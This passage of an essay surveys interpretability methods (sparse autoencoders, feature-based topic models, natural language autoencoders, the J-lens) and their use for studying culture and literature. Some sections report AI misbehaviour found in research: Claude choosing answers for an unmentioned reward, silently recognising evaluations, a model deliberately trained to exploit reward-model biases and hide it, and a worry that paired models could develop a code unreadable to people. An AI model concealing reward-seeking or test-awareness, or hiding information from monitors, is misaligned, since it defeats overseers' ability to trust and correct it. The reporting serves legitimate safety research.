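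Barez and colleagues describe another fault, called absorption, in which a general feature can stay inactive where it should be active because a more specific feature has taken over part of its direction. This makes a feature's inactivity hard to interpret. For example, a feature for Indian festivals might be inactive on a text about Diwali if Diwali has its own feature. A researcher who counted only the general feature would conclude that the model did not connect Diwali with Indian festivals.

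### Simple methods as competitors

Even a stable feature should be compared with simpler methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared ordinary probes with probes that read features, on many classification tasks. The ordinary probes did better when there were enough labelled examples, about 1,000 per task, split equally between the classes. The best evidence in Khanuja and colleagues' study fits this pattern, since their probe recognized countries from plain activations, without a dictionary.

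*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained dictionaries with ones in which part of the network stayed fixed at random values during training. Probes limited to five features scored only 3% to 8% lower with the partly random dictionaries. A high probing score is poor evidence that training found meaningful concepts, because even largely random directions preserve much of the information.

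*AxBench* (2025), the best-known comparison of steering methods, found that simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders and that asking for the intended concept in the prompt worked best. A language model rates each steered text from 0 to 2 on three criteria: whether it is fluent, follows the instruction and includes the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

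Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, defend sparse autoencoders against this result. They suspected that the features were poorly labelled, so they made new labels from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts. A feature that was active mainly on posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature, which *AxBench* had not done. On several of the sites, steering Gemma 2 9B with the relabelled features worked nearly as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. Steering still did worse than prompting.

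A drawback of their reply is that Jørgensen and Hansen needed thousands of labelled posts to choose good features, and anyone with that many labelled texts could also train an ordinary probe.

They have a better argument about the purpose of steering. They call it "controlled damage" to the model and see little use for it in products, but think it can confirm that a researcher has labelled a feature correctly. Their results support this, because features chosen only by their activity on tagged posts usually had the expected effect on Gemma's writing. Even if prompting writes better stories about Thailand, which matters to a company that sells a chatbot, a scholar can still learn something from steering about what a feature represents.

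### Checking a claim about a cultural feature

A researcher should look for counterexamples before citing the olive feature that Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey share as evidence that Gemma represents a common Mediterranean food culture. She needs them because the texts that activate a feature most will usually fit its label. She could try texts about olive groves in California, an olive-green uniform, an offer of an olive branch, and a Greek family meal with no olives. If the feature is active on the grove but not on the meal, it represents olives. If it is also active on the uniform, it may represent only the word.

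She should then repeat the analysis with another dictionary for the same model. Gemma Scope includes dictionaries of different sizes, so she can search a second one for features that are active on the same texts. If she finds a group of features that together do what the original did, her claim should be about the group. If she finds nothing similar, her finding is more about the first dictionary than about Gemma.

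Llama 3.1 8B, which has its own dictionaries, would be a suitable second model. Failure on Llama would limit the claim to Gemma. The claim would be more general if the test succeeded, although both models probably learned from many of the same web pages and could have learned the same cliché.

The simplest baseline is a count of the word "olive". If the count separates the four countries from the rest as well as the feature does, the feature adds nothing to the argument. She should also train an ordinary probe on the same labelled texts. The probe provides a fair comparison, and it can also reveal absorption by picking out Mediterranean texts on which the feature is wrongly inactive.

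Finally, she should intervene on the feature. Barez and colleagues suggest testing whether switching it off removes the concept from the model's answers, whether switching it on produces the concept, and whether the change affects only that concept. She could raise the feature while Gemma writes a recipe that names no country. Her claim would be supported if the recipe gained chickpeas, lemon and a long shared lunch as well as olives, but weakened if it gained only olives. She should compare the effect with that of other equally active features, rather than random ones, and check that Gemma still answers unrelated questions correctly. Cooks from İzmir and Thessaloniki should then read the recipes, since a second language model may have learned about the Mediterranean only from the same web pages as the first.

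## Using a model's features to study a chosen collection of texts

Google does not publish the text it trained Gemma on, so researchers could not trace the olive feature to anything people wrote, even with a thorough test. Researchers who want to make that connection can start from a collection of texts they know well. They can train a small model on the collection and study that model's features, or run the collection through an existing model and record which features activate.

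### A model trained on 37 novels

In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a model only on 37 novels, about 7.6 million tokens, by ten women of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, including Jane Austen, the Brontë sisters, Elizabeth Gaskell and George Eliot. They chose these novelists because all ten wrote repeatedly about gender, marriage, class and morality.

The model imitates the period's prose well for a sentence or two and then becomes incoherent. In one sample, a woman with a faint smile hopes that her companion "will not be able to stay with me". The model's perplexity on text held out of training was 60.4, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among 60 equally likely tokens at each step. On three novels by other women of the period, perplexity rose to 72.4.

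Mahran and Simbeck then trained a sparse autoencoder for each of the model's eight layers, again on the novels. These autoencoders keep the 50 most active features and set the rest to zero, instead of penalizing activity. To find out what the features represent, the researchers wrote 665 short prompts and labeled each with one or more of eleven concepts: female, male, family, marriage, wealth, emotion, love, scandal, duty, class and society. For example, they labeled "his wife" as male, female and marriage.

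For each feature, they ranked the prompts by how active the feature was and computed the average precision for every concept:

AP = (1/R) Σᵣ r / pᵣ

Here R is the number of prompts marked with the concept, and pᵣ is the position of the *r*-th of them in the ranking. If only two prompts concern marriage and a feature ranks them first and fourth, its average precision for marriage is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2, or 0.75. The concept with the highest average precision became the feature's main label, and a strong runner-up became its second label.

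Of the 29,568 features in the eight dictionaries, 523 were selective enough to get a label. The number of labeled features rose from 4 in the first layer to 147 in the seventh. Gender had the most, with 121 for "female" and 74 for "male", while scandal had one. Features with two labels linked gender, family and marriage throughout the model. In the last layer, they also linked marriage strongly to wealth and society, but only weakly to love. This fits novels in which people often marry for money or security, as a character in *Pride and Prejudice* does.

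Mahran and Simbeck also describe "male" as a fairly self-contained concept and "female" as a hub connected to almost everything else. They speculate that this reflects the novels' female point of view, from which men are often objects of description. Their counts do not support the contrast well, since 6 of the 74 "male" features and 10 of the 121 "female" features had no second label, about 8% of each. The contrast seems to be based more on the few strongest features, most of which were for "male".

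### What the model adds to reading and counting

The cluster of gender, family and marriage comes partly from the labels. English words for relatives usually specify gender, so a feature active on "wife" will score well for both "female" and "marriage", regardless of Austen's or Eliot's views on either. The same prompts might produce the same cluster in a model trained on sea stories. Training a second model on novels by men of the period would show which connections are particular to these ten writers.

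The scores are also hard to judge without knowing how common each concept is in the prompts. A feature that ranked the prompts at random would have an average precision of roughly the share of prompts marked with the concept. The average of about 0.30 for the "female" features is therefore good if a tenth of the prompts mention women, but poor if a third do. Mahran and Simbeck describe the prompts as balanced across the concepts but don't give the shares.

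The finding that marriage is linked more strongly with wealth than with love is more interesting, because it follows less directly from the labels. But a scholar could test it without a model by counting how often terms for marriage occur within 50 words of terms for money and of terms for love. The count would take seconds, and she could break it down by author and look up every passage. Mahran and Simbeck did not make this comparison, so it is unclear whether using the model revealed anything that a count would miss. Reading all 37 novels would take about ten weeks of full-time work, but a reader would also notice when a character who praises a rich match is being ridiculed.

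The study is a proof of concept, and its authors acknowledge that other categories, such as religion or education, might have led to other findings. Their choice of categories also limited what they could discover. They trained a method that finds its own groupings, but used it to look up eleven concepts they already had in mind. More than 98% of the features got no label, and many of these may be noise or concern punctuation. But any pattern that literary scholars have not yet named would also be among the unlabeled features.

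### Historical models and the shortage of text

A model that contradicts itself within a sentence is unlikely to have a feature for something as gradual as the failure of a marriage in *Middlemarch*. More training text would help, but nobody can produce more writing from 1850. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) collected 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of them from books in Harvard's library. The collection is about 7,000 times as large as the 37 novels, but less than 2% of the size of AI2's Dolma collection. To make the most of it, they trained their model, TypewriterLM, on it about two and a half times over.

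TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights, correctly answers 43% of the questions on a multiple-choice science test. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model trained on modern text, correctly answers 77%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the test was not written for readers of 1913.

Several other groups have built models with a historical cutoff. Ranke-4B, by a team of economic historians, has versions with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) provides 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, along with models trained from scratch, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) does something similar for classical Chinese. One of the largest is Talkie, with 13 billion weights and 260 billion tokens of English from before 1930. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), researchers build such models because telling a current model to act as if it knew nothing after some date does not reliably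 remove its later knowledge.

Later knowledge can get into historical models too, because scanned books often carry library stamps, catalog notes and modern editors' remarks. One model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 produced the words "Digitized by Google", and Talkie correctly identified the US president in 1936. Luo and colleagues tested for such leaks with descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. For each description, they measured how improbable the model found the text:

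bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) / length in bytes

If a model gives an 80-byte description a probability of 2⁻⁹⁶, the result is 96 / 80 = 1.2 bits per byte. The historical models' values rose for events after their cutoffs, while those of the modern Llama 3.1 8B stayed fairly flat.

Post-training can also introduce modern ideas. Luo and colleagues allowed only answers whose words came from a historical source passage, apart from a few function words. But Claude wrote the questions for their first 1,000 examples, and people then checked them for modern knowledge. A study of features can avoid this problem by using the base version, which the team also released.

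A cutoff date does not give a model a single viewpoint. When Nelson and Einhorn tried Talkie, its assumptions seemed closer to the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries than to the years just before 1930. A feature for marriage in TypewriterLM would draw on sermons, law books and novels from two centuries. Researchers have to choose between a small collection whose writers they can name and one large enough to train a capable model. A middle option is to divide the text by period, as one team did when it trained small models on five periods of English.

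### Topics made of features

The shortage matters much less if researchers run their collection through a model that has already learned the language elsewhere. The results then have to compete with topic models, which scholars have long used to sort collections too large to read. The best-known topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. The probability that a randomly chosen word in a document is *w* is:

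P(w) = θ₁β₁(w) + θ₂β₂(w) + …

θ₁ is the first topic's share of the document, and β₁(w) is the probability of the word in that topic. Suppose a poem is 70% religion and 30% the sea, and "grace" has a probability of 2% in the first topic and 0.1% in the second. Its probability in the poem is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.001, or about 1.4%. The software searches for the shares and probabilities that best fit the word counts of all the documents. The researcher chooses the number of topics but not their subjects.

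Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025) replaced the words with features in *Model Directions, Not Words*. They ran documents through Gemma 2 9B and used a ready-made dictionary of about 16,000 features from Gemma Scope, with labels from Neuronpedia. A feature counts as present at a token only if its activity is in the top fifth of the nonzero values recorded on the dictionary's training text. If a feature for religious devotion passes that threshold at 12 tokens of a poem, its count is 12, as it would be for a word that occurs 12 times. A language model then removes features that are merely grammatical or look spurious, and LDA runs as usual on the rest. They call the result a mechanistic topic model.

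One example is "On Being Brought from Africa to America", an eight-line poem by Phillis Wheatley, who was enslaved as a child and taken to Boston. Ordinary LDA assigned it a religious topic and two broad poetic ones. The mechanistic version also assigned it a religious topic, but its other two topics concerned history and civic life, and race and cultural identity. Word counts reveal little about such a short poem, so it helps to use a model that connects its words with others. But Gemma has probably also learned from modern essays about the poem, so the topic of race and cultural identity may come partly from critics' writing about it.

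To compare the methods more broadly, Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a document with the topics that two models had assigned to it and asked which set described it better. They converted the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If one model's rating is higher by *D* points, its expected share of wins is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The mechanistic version had the higher rating in 42 of 48 cases, which covered eight collections, three kinds of topic model and two ways of presenting the topics. On the three collections that the team expected to be hardest (short Reddit comments, poems and creative stories), it led by an average of 195 points, which corresponds to winning about 75% of comparisons. When 68 people made similar judgments on Wikipedia articles and poems, their ratings agreed well with GPT-4.1's.

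Some of mechanistic LDA's advantage comes from the wording of its topics. A judge can match a poem to a phrase such as "race and cultural identity" more easily than to a list of ten words. When Zheng and colleagues had a language model summarize both kinds of topic in a sentence, mechanistic LDA's lead over ordinary LDA on the poems fell from 89 points to 14, or from winning about 63% of comparisons to about 52%. It kept a large lead on the Reddit comments and the stories. On summaries of congressional bills, whose exact terms matter, all three word-based models did better when the judge saw their keywords.

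The two methods also sort some collections differently. On the bills and on Wikipedia articles, over 70% of the mechanistic topics correlated at 0.5 or higher with an ordinary LDA topic across the documents, so the methods found mostly the same themes. On the poems and Reddit comments, almost none did. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence of new topics. But two runs of ordinary LDA might also disagree on texts this short, and comparing them would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

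### Documents as lists of features

Topic models combine features into themes, but Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) keep them separate in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They run each document through Llama 3.3 70B, which they call the reader, and record each feature's highest activity on any token. This turns the document into a list of 65,536 numbers, most of which have a label. The reader does not have to be the model that wrote the text, so the method works on novels, posts or a closed chatbot's answers.

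To compare two collections, the researchers take the share of documents in which each feature is active in one collection and subtract the share in the other. Comparing chatbots' answers this way, they found that Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities more often than nine other leading models. For example, when a riddle mentioned only a carton but asked how many eggs had left "the basket", Grok-4 noted that there was no basket. Using a language model to compare the answers directly cost two to eight times as much and revealed smaller differences.

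Ordinary embeddings tend to group texts by subject. When Jiang and colleagues used them on 1,000 solutions to school math problems, the groups concerned money, time and counting objects. They then grouped the solutions using only the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". The new groups differed in how people explained the solution, for example with "first" and "then" or with "so" and "since". These groups were less distinct than the subject groups. Given only descriptions of the groups, a language model put 55% to 75% of the solutions in the right one, compared with over 90% for two of the three subject groups. A historian could use the same technique to group letters by tone instead of topic.

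The toolkit can also search for features that occur together. It uses a normalized form of mutual information:

NPMI = log [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))] / −log P(i, j)

P(i) is the share of documents in which feature *i* is active, and P(i, j) is the share in which features *i* and *j* are both active. If each is active in 10% of documents, the value is 1 when they always occur together and 0 when they occur together in 1% of documents, as chance predicts. The researchers discard pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", because their connection is obvious.

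They applied this to 10,000 examples from the public post-training data of Tulu 3, an assistant based on Llama 3.1 8B. Features for math and lists in the questions tended to appear with features for hope in the answers, because many answers to math questions included "I hope it is correct". The team then gave Tulu new questions and found that it had learned the phrase. Tulu used it most for problems with several parts and a named character, including some about programming. Meta's own assistant version of Llama never used it.

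*GPT and Prejudice* was looking for this kind of connection between a pattern in a known collection and the behavior of a model trained on it. Jiang and colleagues could confirm the connection by reading the examples and testing Tulu. A language model they asked to find correlations in the data did not find it. A list of the most frequently repeated phrases in the answers would probably have revealed it too, but they did not try one.

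### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use such results to defend sparse autoencoders against the disappointing comparisons with probes and prompts. They point out that in those comparisons, the researcher already has a concept and wants to detect it or make a model write about it. Someone who asks which properties of a headline attract readers still has to find the concept. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are especially good at discovering such concepts, even if other methods are better at acting on known ones.

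Their explanation for the difference is plausible. A dictionary can only approximate a model's activations, so a probe trained on the features has less information than one trained on the activations. But training a probe requires labelled examples of a concept someone has already chosen, while a dictionary provides a long list of candidate concepts, from which a researcher can select those that predict whatever interests her.

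There is also a mathematical argument for treating features as themes. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, adapt LDA by assuming that a document's embedding *D* is the sum of many small contributions, each along the direction of one topic, plus noise. Under their assumptions, the most probable topic strengths *a* are the ones that minimize

(1/2σ²) ‖D − Wa‖² + β Σₖ aₖ

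*W* contains the topic directions, σ² is the variance of the noise, and a larger β makes small strengths more likely under the model. The expression is a squared error plus a penalty on activity, as is the loss of the autoencoder that Anthropic trained on Claude. A direction can be both a theme and a direction for steering, so the mathematics supports only the first half of Girrbach and Akata's conclusion that features are themes rather than directions for steering. Zheng and colleagues built steering directions from their topics, and a judge choosing between steered and unsteered texts picked a steered one as closest to the topic at least 84% of the time, where chance would be 50%. They did not compare steering with asking for the topic in a prompt.

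The main evidence for discovery comes from a method that the same five authors developed earlier. It trains a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of the texts under study, selects features that predict an outcome and has a language model describe them. In tests on data such as headlines and congressional speeches, it produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counts of short phrases or prompting, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The features learned from the speeches included some promising concepts, such as criticism of Congress for inaction, and useless ones, such as people named Katie or Kathryn.

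Faulty features are also less of a problem in discovery than in detection. Once a feature has suggested a concept, the researcher can have people or a language model mark the concept in the texts and stop using the feature. A feature labelled "Morocco" that is also active on "morsel" would then do little harm, because the marked texts would show whether Morocco matters.

This check can eliminate false discoveries, but it can't reveal concepts that the search missed because no feature represents them. It is also important because the lists are so long. If none of 16,000 features had anything to do with an outcome, about 800 would still pass a test at the usual 5% level, and the features in Jiang and colleagues' dictionary can form over two billion pairs. A scholar who finds a striking pattern should therefore test it on texts she did not use in the search.

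On this evidence, the distinction is a good guide to where to use sparse autoencoders, but it does not show that they are the best tool for discovery in every collection. They have a clear advantage on some short or abstract texts, although keywords worked better for the bills and a phrase count might have been enough for Tulu. Peng and colleagues accept that features may yet become more useful for acting on known concepts.

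### Where the categories come from

A feature can reflect the texts under study, other people's texts or both, depending on what the researchers used to train the model and the dictionary.

| Study | Text used to train the model | Text used to train the dictionary | Texts under study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahran and Simbeck | The 37 novels | The 37 novels | The 37 novels |
| Peng and colleagues' earlier method | Broad modern text | The headlines or speeches | The headlines or speeches |
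| Zheng and colleagues | Broad modern text | Broad modern text | Poems, bills, Reddit comments and others |
| Jiang and colleagues | Broad modern text | A million chatbot conversations | Mostly chatbot answers and training data |

In *GPT and Prejudice*, the features come from patterns in the novels, although the researchers chose the eleven concepts used to label them. Gemma's dictionary would be almost the same without the ten women's novels. Running the novels through Gemma therefore shows only which of its existing features they activate, and a distinction that mattered in 1815 but hardly occurs in modern text may not have a feature at all.

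Jiang and colleagues used a dictionary trained on people's conversations with chatbots. It was best at finding documents with a given property in collections that resembled those conversations, such as chatbot answers. When they searched for a model stuck in a repetitive loop, it found a French text that repeated the same few words, while an ordinary embedding found a text about such loops. This is impressive, but few scholars of the novel need to search for that property.

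A considerable advantage of borrowing an existing model's features is that a scholar can run novels by women and novels by men through the same model and compare the two collections feature by feature. If she trained a separate model on each collection, she would get two dictionaries whose features do not correspond. She would have to split the novels first, because the service that Jiang and colleagues used accepts only 2,048 tokens at a time. The 37 novels would make about 3,700 pieces.

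Zheng and colleagues recommend training or adapting the dictionary on the collection so that its features suit the texts. A scholar could do this for the novels by running them through the base version of TypewriterLM, which was trained on far more text than Mahran and Simbeck's model and, apart from leaks, on no modern criticism. A modern language model would probably still write the feature labels, so someone who knows the period should check them. In Austen, for example, "a good living" is a well-paid post in the church, but an automatic label could easily describe it as a comfortable lifestyle.

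## Translating activations into sentences

A feature's label has to fit every text on which the feature is active, so it reveals little about any particular passage. In May 2026, Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al.), which presents a method for training language models to describe activations directly, without a dictionary of features. The method produces a whole paragraph about one token in one text.

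### How a natural language autoencoder works

The method uses two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations for a single token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Anthropic explains that it needs the reconstructor because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can grade a description directly. Researchers can instead compare the rebuilt activations with the originals.

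A language model turns every token into a list of numbers, so the verbalizer can also take a list of activations as input. The verbalizer's prompt contains a placeholder token, and the software replaces its embedding with the activations. The reconstructor, which is cut off after the layer under study, processes the description. A learned formula then converts the reconstructor's activations at the last token into the rebuilt list.

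If *h* is the original list and ĥ the rebuilt one, training tries to reduce the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean of all the activations. Suppose the average squared distance is 0.5 between the original activations and the mean, and 0.15 between the originals and their reconstructions. The score is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A reconstructor that always returned the mean, whatever the description, would score 0.

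Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. The score doesn't require readable English, so the two copies could develop a code that people can't read. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which produced scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. The main training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

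The researchers checked the descriptions for a hidden code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information must be in the descriptions' meaning rather than their exact wording.

### From a rabbit to the Russian language

The team built these translators for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On five tests where the researchers knew what the activations should contain, the descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only a little. On a classification test, Opus 4.6's translator improved from 83% to 86%.

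In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends with a man grabbing a carrot. It normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of the activations at the line break mentioned a rabbit before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both descriptions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other and steered Claude with the difference. About half the time, Claude then ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

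The edit put the word "mouse" into the description, so the steering might just have made Claude more likely to say "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. The description had evidently captured something that affected Claude's choice, although the behavior depended on small details of the prompt.

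The most interesting case for cultural research is a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. For example, Claude replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian even at tokens before "vodka", and Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before Claude used it. Claude seemed to have inferred from slight cues that the writer was not a native English speaker.

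Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English alongside replies left in the original language, and they later found such examples. Finding them is the best evidence in the study that the descriptions are useful, because the examples exist whether or not anyone believes the descriptions. A sociolinguist could use the same technique on an open model to learn which phrases lead it to treat a writer as foreign.

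The researchers also looked for signs that Claude recognized a test without saying so. They read descriptions of 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned being tested in its written answers. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions. Rewriting the test questions to sound more like real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged. This matters for survey research because a model that recognizes a questionnaire about religion as a standard test may answer its questions differently than it would in conversation.

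### A hidden motive

A harder trial used a version of Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. They had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of the networks that score chatbots' answers during post-training. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned to expect higher scores for them.

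Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find out why the model behaved oddly. Agents that could read the descriptions found the cause without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The agents' success is encouraging for scholars of culture, who often look for that kind of connection.

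This result has two limitations. The verbalizer was a copy of the corrupted model, so its weights already contained the invented study. The result also depended heavily on the choice of layer. A translator for a layer just before the midpoint produced sentences about the scoring networks, while one for a layer two thirds of the way through produced sentences only about the separate habits.

### Fluent and wrong

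The descriptions contain many false statements. For example, the verbalizer described a text about Korean historical records as referring to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty, but the text did not mention these annals. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text's subject. Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. The overall rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, while the prose got worse.

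In principle, researchers should be able to use the reconstructor to find false claims, because deleting a false claim should do little harm to the reconstruction. On average, deleting true claims did more harm than deleting false ones, but the results varied too much to check individual claims this way.

They could measure these errors because they had the text that Claude was processing. They have no such record of what Claude "suspected" or "intended", so they can't measure how often the descriptions get that wrong. There is also no record to check a description that attributes a view of marriage to a model.

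The Korean example also suggests a particular risk for cultural research, because the verbalizer supplied a famous source that would have suited the subject. If the text were about a little-known village ritual, the verbalizer might supply details from a famous ritual. A reader who didn't know the village would find the result plausible.

Researchers can instead train a model to answer questions about activations, such as which language the text is in. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this and found that simple rewording shifted the scores by up to 10 percentage points, a problem that prompting also has. The model could also give wrong answers confidently, and the team found these errors harder to detect than errors in unprompted descriptions because the model can build a plausible answer around the question.

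The amount of computation required is another limit. For Gemma 3 27B, the main training took a day and a half on 16 data-center GPUs. Describing every token of a 150,000-token novel would produce about 75 million tokens of commentary, roughly ten times the combined length of the 37 novels in *GPT and Prejudice*. Scholars can skip the training by using translators that the team released for several open models, and Neuronpedia (2026) lets visitors try some of these translators in a browser. They would still have to choose which passages to describe.

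### J-space

In July 2026, another Anthropic team, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which gets words from activations without having a model write about them. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the lens measures the average causal effect of activations on the model's eventual output across many contexts.

A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Suppose a small increase in one activation raises the later score for "France" at a rate of 0.2 in one context and 0.6 in another, an average of 0.4. For a second activation, the average is −0.1. In simplified form, the lens multiplies each activation by its average effect and adds up the results. If the two activations are 2 and 1, "France" gets a total of 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.1, or 0.7. The words with the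 highest totals are the ones the model is most disposed to output, even if it never outputs them.

The team calls the activity that the lens picks out J-space. They had searched only for activity that the model could put into words, but found that the model also uses it in other ways. According to Anthropic, once "France" is active in J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. The researchers compare J-space to the "global workspace" theory in neuroscience, in which a small part of the brain's activity is available for report and deliberate reasoning while the rest runs automatically.

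J-space makes up a small part of the model's activity, and its patterns are smaller in magnitude than other representations. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), locates it in a band of intermediate layers. When Anthropic's researchers prevented Claude from using it, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning abilities. Fluent speech, correct grammar and the recall of simple facts do not depend on it. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the research does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

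The parts outside J-space may matter more for the study of culture. Speakers usually choose a polite form of address or a regional phrase without deliberating, and a model may well do the same. If so, a linguist who searched J-space for politeness could find nothing, even if politeness affected every sentence the model wrote. The linguist's probe on ordinary activations would be a better tool for that question.

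The lens is also limited to single tokens. "France" is one token, but a concept such as arranged marriage has no token of its own, and in some languages the tokenizer splits many words into pieces. The lens can show such concepts only through related words, so it probably works best for things that have a short English name.

Its readings are also noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some of the token positions in the average contribute mostly noise. Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It also filters out words that seem spurious. This helps researchers who want to follow a model's reasoning, but a historian might want to see the discarded words, because an odd association can be a finding.

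### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its original goal of breaking a model into understandable parts and explaining how they work together. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defense.

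One reason for the change is that written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps. Another reason is that AI systems have recently attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigating these incidents requires finding out what the model was "thinking" at the time. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

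Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, disagrees that the original goal was too ambitious. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that most neurons in language models are now understandable without a sparse autoencoder. He thinks researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, made sense, but 99% to 100% of them did after later improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data.

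Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the figure comes from an image model. If the hypothesis also holds for language models, scholars could study a model's own units instead of a second network's dictionary. They would still face much of the difficulty Lindsey describes, because knowing what each neuron represents does not explain how billions of connections turn a question into an answer.

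Safety teams and cultural researchers also need different things from a translation. A safety monitor can be useful even if many of its alarms are false, as long as someone investigates them, but a historian who quotes a description as evidence of how a model represents colonialism needs that description to be right.

### A language model interpreting a language model

People who read texts for a living have some advantages with this material because they know how to compare several accounts of one event, notice recurring themes and distrust a detail that fits too well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly recommend reading the descriptions for repeated themes rather than single claims. An anthropologist could collect descriptions of the activations at the same point in fifty wedding speeches and code them as she would code interviews. However, she would be coding one language model's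 descriptions of another, written in words that both models learned from people.

The circularity begins with the preparatory summaries, for which the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine which aspects of a text a language model would use to predict the next words. They acknowledge that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. The summaries had short paragraphs with bold headings, and the verbalizers kept this style throughout later training. They may also have kept Claude's habits of interpretation, such as which aspects of a text it tends to mention.

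The reconstruction score does not remove this problem, because it measures how much a description conveys to a copy of the model. Suppose the activations for a Greek family meal encode olives, a grandmother and a long table, but the verbalizer writes only "a Greek family meal". The reconstructor has the same associations as the original model, so it may supply the olives and the grandmother itself. The score would then be high, though a human reader would not have learned what the activations contained. Translating the description into French would not reveal this, because the French phrase would prompt the same associations.

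Claude models did much of the checking as well. Haiku 4.5 judged whether claims about the texts were true, and other graders looked for signs that Claude recognized it was being tested. To check the grading for test recognition, two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them. This is good evidence that the grader read the descriptions as a person would, but not that the descriptions were correct. Barez and colleagues treat models that interpret themselves as a research approach in its own right, and list the relation between interpretation and truth among the field's open problems.

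A verbalizer's descriptions need to be checked against evidence other than a language model's account. Suppose a verbalizer describes a story about a dowry as concerning a backward custom. A researcher could change "backward" to "respected", steer the model with the resulting difference in activations, and see whether it continues the story more sympathetically. She could then compare the effect with that of an equally large edit on another subject. If only the edit about respect changed the tone, the judgment probably came from the model under study rather than from the verbalizer's writing style.

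She could also train two verbalizers for the same model, one prepared with summaries by Claude and the other with summaries by a Chinese model such as Qwen. A judgment that appeared only with Claude's summaries would probably come from Claude, while one that appeared with both would be more credible.

### Structure without a human name

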